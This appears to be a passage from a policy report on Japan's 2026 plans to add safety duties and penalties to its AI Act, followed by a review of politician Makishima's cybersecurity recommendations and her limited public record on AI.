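Those duties came up again in the autumn of 2026, when a government working group on the legal framework held its first meeting on 28 October. Some of the people involved had worked on the 2023 white paper. Akihisa Shiozaki, formerly of the AI project team, opened the meeting as state minister at the Cabinet Office, and the lawyers Atsushi Okada and Keiji Tonomura were among the group's seven members.

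The discussion soon turned to the limits of Article 16. According to the news site 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), members said that voluntary information-gathering worked in some cases but not others. One problem was that Article 16 refers to rights violations that have already happened, so members asked whether the government could demand a report when a violation was only likely.

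The working group's outline of 18 November gave a more concrete reason for change. Some companies had not cooperated with the government's investigations under Article 16. As 日本時事新聞 reported in *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026), the outline did not name the companies or describe the investigations.

The table compares the current Act with the changes in the outline.

| | AI Act of 2025 | Outline of 18 November 2026 |
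|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Businesses that develop, provide or use AI | Providers of highly capable AI services with a certain level of use in Japan, including foreign companies |
| Main duties | Try to use AI; cooperate with government policy | Take safety measures; report serious harm; answer government requests for information |
| Government powers | Gather information, guide and advise | Also demand reports, recommend safety measures and issue orders |
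| Penalties | None | For failing to report or disobeying orders |

The new duties would concern a narrow group of dangers, including cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and serious disruption caused by AI that behaves unexpectedly. The last of these goes beyond the dangers in the 2023 white paper. The working group was also reluctant to place the same duties on companies that only build another provider's AI into their own products.

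The government would first ask a provider for information or tell it what to improve. It could penalize the provider only for failing to comply, not directly for poor safety measures. The working group called this an "indirect" penalty. The group still thought regulating AI development and use as such was inappropriate.

The outline did not say how capable an AI system must be to fall under the rules. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took at least 10^25 calculations, and California's threshold for frontier models is 10^26. One argument in the working group was that the computing power needed to reach a given capability would fall over time, so Japan would also need to measure what a model could do. In 2025, the study group had raised a similar objection to regulation by size.

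On 27 November the government presented an outline of the bill. According to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026), the government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to parliament. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports possible fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), on-site inspections and prison terms of up to a year. These details could change, and until parliament passes an amendment, the AI Act has no penalties.

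### Arguments for and against the light approach

Habuka defended the light approach by arguing that AI mostly makes existing risks larger and creates few new ones. Companies that misuse personal data, for example, can break privacy law whether or not they use AI. But laws for particular industries mainly govern the use of AI. As the working group heard in October 2026, they do not cover the development or testing of models, so a developer could create a dangerous model before any of these laws applied.

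Another argument is that a law without penalties can be easier to use. At a meeting of the AI Strategy Council in June 2025, one member said that authorities often hesitated to enforce strict laws in unclear cases. Without penalties, officials and companies could raise problems early and investigate them with less fear, according to the minutes, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). The companies that later refused to cooperate are evidence against this hope, but nobody has said how many there were, so they do not show that the approach failed in general. Still, the government may need information most from the companies least willing to give it.

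Supporters also fear that binding rules would discourage innovation. That was a good reason not to impose duties on every Japanese company that uses AI. It is a weaker objection to the 2026 plan, because the plan covers only highly capable services and many of their providers already have duties under European or Californian law. Providers would have even less extra work if Japan accepted the same reports as other governments. But the thresholds would have to be clear, because companies unsure whether the law covered them might still hold back from innovating.

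Anthropic and Google, which both have a stake in the outcome, disagreed when the working group consulted them. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers. It also wanted its Hiroshima reports to count towards any legal reporting duty. Google warned against rigid rules and opposed requirements that companies would have to meet before releasing a model.

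Critics of soft law point out that guidelines often fail to reach small companies and that people with bad intentions ignore them. CSIS makes both points but thinks soft law may still work in Japan, because most Japanese businesses follow such norms. That reason applies less to the most capable models, since their developers are mostly foreign. Penalties may not influence those developers either. A fine of 100 million yen is small for a company the size of Google, and if Japan could not enforce its orders abroad, the burden would fall mainly on Japanese developers.

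Habuka supported the light approach but saw a further problem with voluntary disclosure. A company that answers the government's questions may be criticized for what it reveals, while one that stays silent escapes scrutiny. Habuka proposed keeping sensitive answers confidential and using them to collect good practice. This would protect companies that cooperate but do nothing about those that refuse. Probably the best argument for the amendment is that a penalty for refusing to report would reduce the advantage of staying silent.

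Any such duty would also require officials who could understand the reports. CSIS warned in 2025 that the government had few AI experts, partly because it usually employs civil servants for life. The working group's plan to expand AISI's role is therefore as important as the penalties, and the LDP's proposals on AISI's staff and pay would help determine whether it could do the job.

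## Makishima's own proposals and statements on security, AI and regulation

Makishima's best-documented policy work since leaving the cabinet is on cybersecurity. In April 2023 the LDP's digital security project team, which she chaired, recommended ways to protect government systems, companies and public debate from attack. The team mentioned AI only once in its recommendations. General web searches turned up no statement by her on generative AI, the Hiroshima AI Process or the AI Act of 2025, but parliamentary minutes, press conferences and interviews may contain some.

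### Working with companies and allies

In December 2022 the Japanese government adopted a national security strategy that made cyber defence a top priority. Makishima's team then heard from American, British and Australian authorities and from private companies. The team finished its recommendations on 19 April 2023, and the party published them as an annex to *Digital Nippon 2023*.

The team learned from the war in Ukraine that attackers now tend to disable computer systems and infrastructure before fighting starts, and that they attack across national borders and hit both public and private targets. It concluded that Japan had to organise its cooperation with allies and companies in peacetime.

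The FBI told the team that even in the United States no single organisation could handle everything before, during and after an incident. In Japan, for example, an industry body called the Software Association of Japan contributed a great deal to the first response when Osaka General Medical Center suffered a cyber incident.

The team therefore wanted the government to hold regular exchanges with companies, modelled on the American Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. Officials would remove the secret parts of their intelligence and pass the rest to companies running important infrastructure. In return, companies would report what they had seen. Foreign authorities had stressed that such exchanges work only if both sides trust each other and benefit.

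A more unusual idea was a "Cyber Guardian League", where hackers could practise their skills and the country could find experts. The team also asked the government to consider exempting practical security research from the laws on malicious code and unauthorised access. The request makes sense because researchers who study attacks may need to handle the same tools as attackers. The team left open the difficult question of who counts as a researcher.

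Its main domestic model was the Tokyo Olympics and Paralympics, where the organisers blocked 450 million attacks and there was no major disruption. The lack of disruption is better evidence that the defence worked than the number of blocked attacks, because automated attempts can easily run into the millions.

The team gave much of the credit to the National center of Incident readiness and Strategy for Cybersecurity (NISC), the government's cybersecurity office. Before the games, NISC had drawn up model risks for each type of important service and told operators which ones they might have missed. The government was already planning to replace NISC with a stronger body, and Makishima's team wanted that body to both make policy and deal with incidents, as NISC did. The team also suggested learning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had brought together cybersecurity work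 from several ministries.

### From undersea cables to disinformation

The team sorted the technical and organisational work into seven layers: physical systems, software, data, content, people, operations and international cooperation.

On physical infrastructure, it recommended better protection for data centres, satellites and undersea cables, including the stations where the cables come ashore. It also recommended putting more cloud services through the government's security assessment, with lower costs and shorter reviews for applicants.

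The team recommended work on software bills of materials, which list the components in a program. Most programs contain components that other people wrote, and when someone discovers a flaw in one, an organisation with these lists can quickly look up which of its programs are affected. The United States was moving towards requiring suppliers to certify the security of software they sold to the government. The team wanted Japan to examine the costs and other difficulties and then consider standards as strict as those of other major countries.

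The team addressed the classification of information and access to it together, because rules on secret information depend on knowing who may see it. The government would first classify its information by sensitivity, then decide which staff could see each class, run background checks with their consent, and set penalties for breaches. The team also wanted the system to match those of Japan's allies.

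People who move between ministries and private companies complicate this, since a system has to recognise them as the same person in each job. The team asked for research into how to identify them reliably. In the main text of *Digital Nippon 2023*, the party's Digital Society Headquarters suggested considering the My Number card for this.

The content layer dealt with disinformation. The team proposed a system for collecting and analysing information online, and a four-step routine for using it:

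1. Watch what is happening in real time.
2. Identify the attacker, the aim and the target.
3. Decide how to respond.
4. Act on the decision.

The team also asked the government to study how to restrain people and organisations that deliberately spread falsehoods, and how to make others more careful about what they pass on.

This is the weakest part of the recommendations. Engineers can often establish that someone has broken into a server, but people can much more easily dispute whether a political claim is false or malicious. The team did not say who would judge such claims, and it proposed no safeguards for free expression.

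For the last two layers, operations and international cooperation, the team wanted the new body to keep the trust that NISC had built with companies over about 20 years. The team also called for Japan to build closer ties with the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and to join exercises with them.

### A larger role for the Digital Agency

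Makishima's team wanted her former ministry, the Digital Agency, to lead the work of strengthening digital systems in both government and business. Its requests included:

- setting technical standards and using government purchasing to spread them
- monitoring government systems continuously and showing the results on a dashboard
- taking responsibility for the security of the shared government network and cloud
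- passing what it learned from monitoring to the new cybersecurity body

Purchasing would give the agency a kind of influence it lacked during the review of analogue rules. A supplier that wants a government contract has to meet the conditions, even if no law imposes them on the whole industry. Purchasing conditions have less effect on companies that don't sell to the government.

An agency that both runs systems and answers for their security may also be slow to expose its own mistakes. The team partly addressed this by asking the new body to use NISC's powers to audit other parts of government. The team also asked for money and staff to match the agency's new duties, but gave no figures.

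Much of this added detail to plans the government already had, including the replacement of NISC and the design of security clearances. The team's most distinctive contribution was to give the Digital Agency a central role. Makishima was responsible for the recommendations as chair, but they are the team's position and do not show which ideas were hers.

### One mention of AI

The team mentioned AI only in the closing remarks, where it said the rapid development of AI, web3 and blockchain required cybersecurity to enter a new phase. It did not explain what that phase would involve.

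The omission matters most for disinformation. The AI project team's white paper, finished six days earlier, had warned of deepfakes of politicians. Makishima's team discussed the people who create and spread falsehoods, but not the AI tools that let them produce more. This may be because the party had assigned AI to a separate team, though deepfakes are relevant to both teams' work.

In its December 2025 proposal on AISI, the LDP said the institute should have more cybersecurity experts and work with its foreign counterparts, so that Japan could deal with both AI-driven attacks and AI-based defences. The proposal does not link this request to Makishima or to her team's work in 2023.

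### Party and parliamentary posts since 2024

The LDP's *デジタル・ニッポン 2024* lists Makishima in May 2024 as secretary-general of the Digital Society Headquarters, the post she had held the year before. She also chaired its cybersecurity project team, apparently the successor to the digital security team. The cybersecurity team's 2024 recommendations were about resilience against what it called a constant emergency. As in 2023, she was not an officer of the AI project team, which Taira still chaired.

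It is unclear which digital posts Makishima has held since May 2024. The *Profile* on her website runs to her election to a sixth term in February 2026 but lists no party post after 2020. It also omits the digital posts she held in 2023 and 2024, so the lack of later entries is not evidence that she gave them up. The profile lists responsibility for the government's Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters among her ministerial duties, which supports the cybersecurity post given in her WorldPride Amsterdam biography. That biography lists digital policy, cybersecurity and democratic governance as part of her current work.

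Makishima does not appear among the 18 members of a cross-party study group on AI and democracy, founded in October 2025. This is weak evidence about her interest in AI, because the group planned for only one to three members from each party. Taira and Takahiro Anno of the party Team Mirai lead the group, and the other LDP members are Akihisa Shiozaki and Hideto Kawasaki. In *立法府機能強化に向けた提言* (2026), the group proposed that parliamentary staff use AI to summarise documents, check draft laws and write minutes, with a person making the final check. It also proposed letting members use tablets in the chamber and, in limited cases, attend remotely.

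### Her views on AI and the party line

Makishima came closest to taking her own position on AI in 2022, when, as minister, she presented the plan under which AI image recognition could take over some inspectors' judgements if trials showed that it worked. The plan fits the party's later enthusiasm for AI in government. But it concerned particular inspections, so it is not evidence of her views on civil servants using chatbots or on the duties that AI developers should have.

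Only the party's position on regulation is on record. In *Digital Nippon 2024*, the headquarters argued against one-sided regulation of services as unpredictable as generative AI. It wanted providers and users to help improve these services step by step.

The party was taking a firmer line by April 2026. According to the Miami Herald, it asked the government to study penalties for businesses that ignored requests for information under the AI Act. It also wanted the government to be more active against services that repeatedly produced copyright-infringing material. It is unclear whether Makishima supported either request.

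The searches also found no statement by her on catastrophic risks from AI or on licensing developers. *Digital Nippon 2024* does cite *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about machines that far exceed human abilities. But it uses the book to argue that Japan needs a better data strategy, and does not discuss Bostrom's warnings about losing control of such machines.
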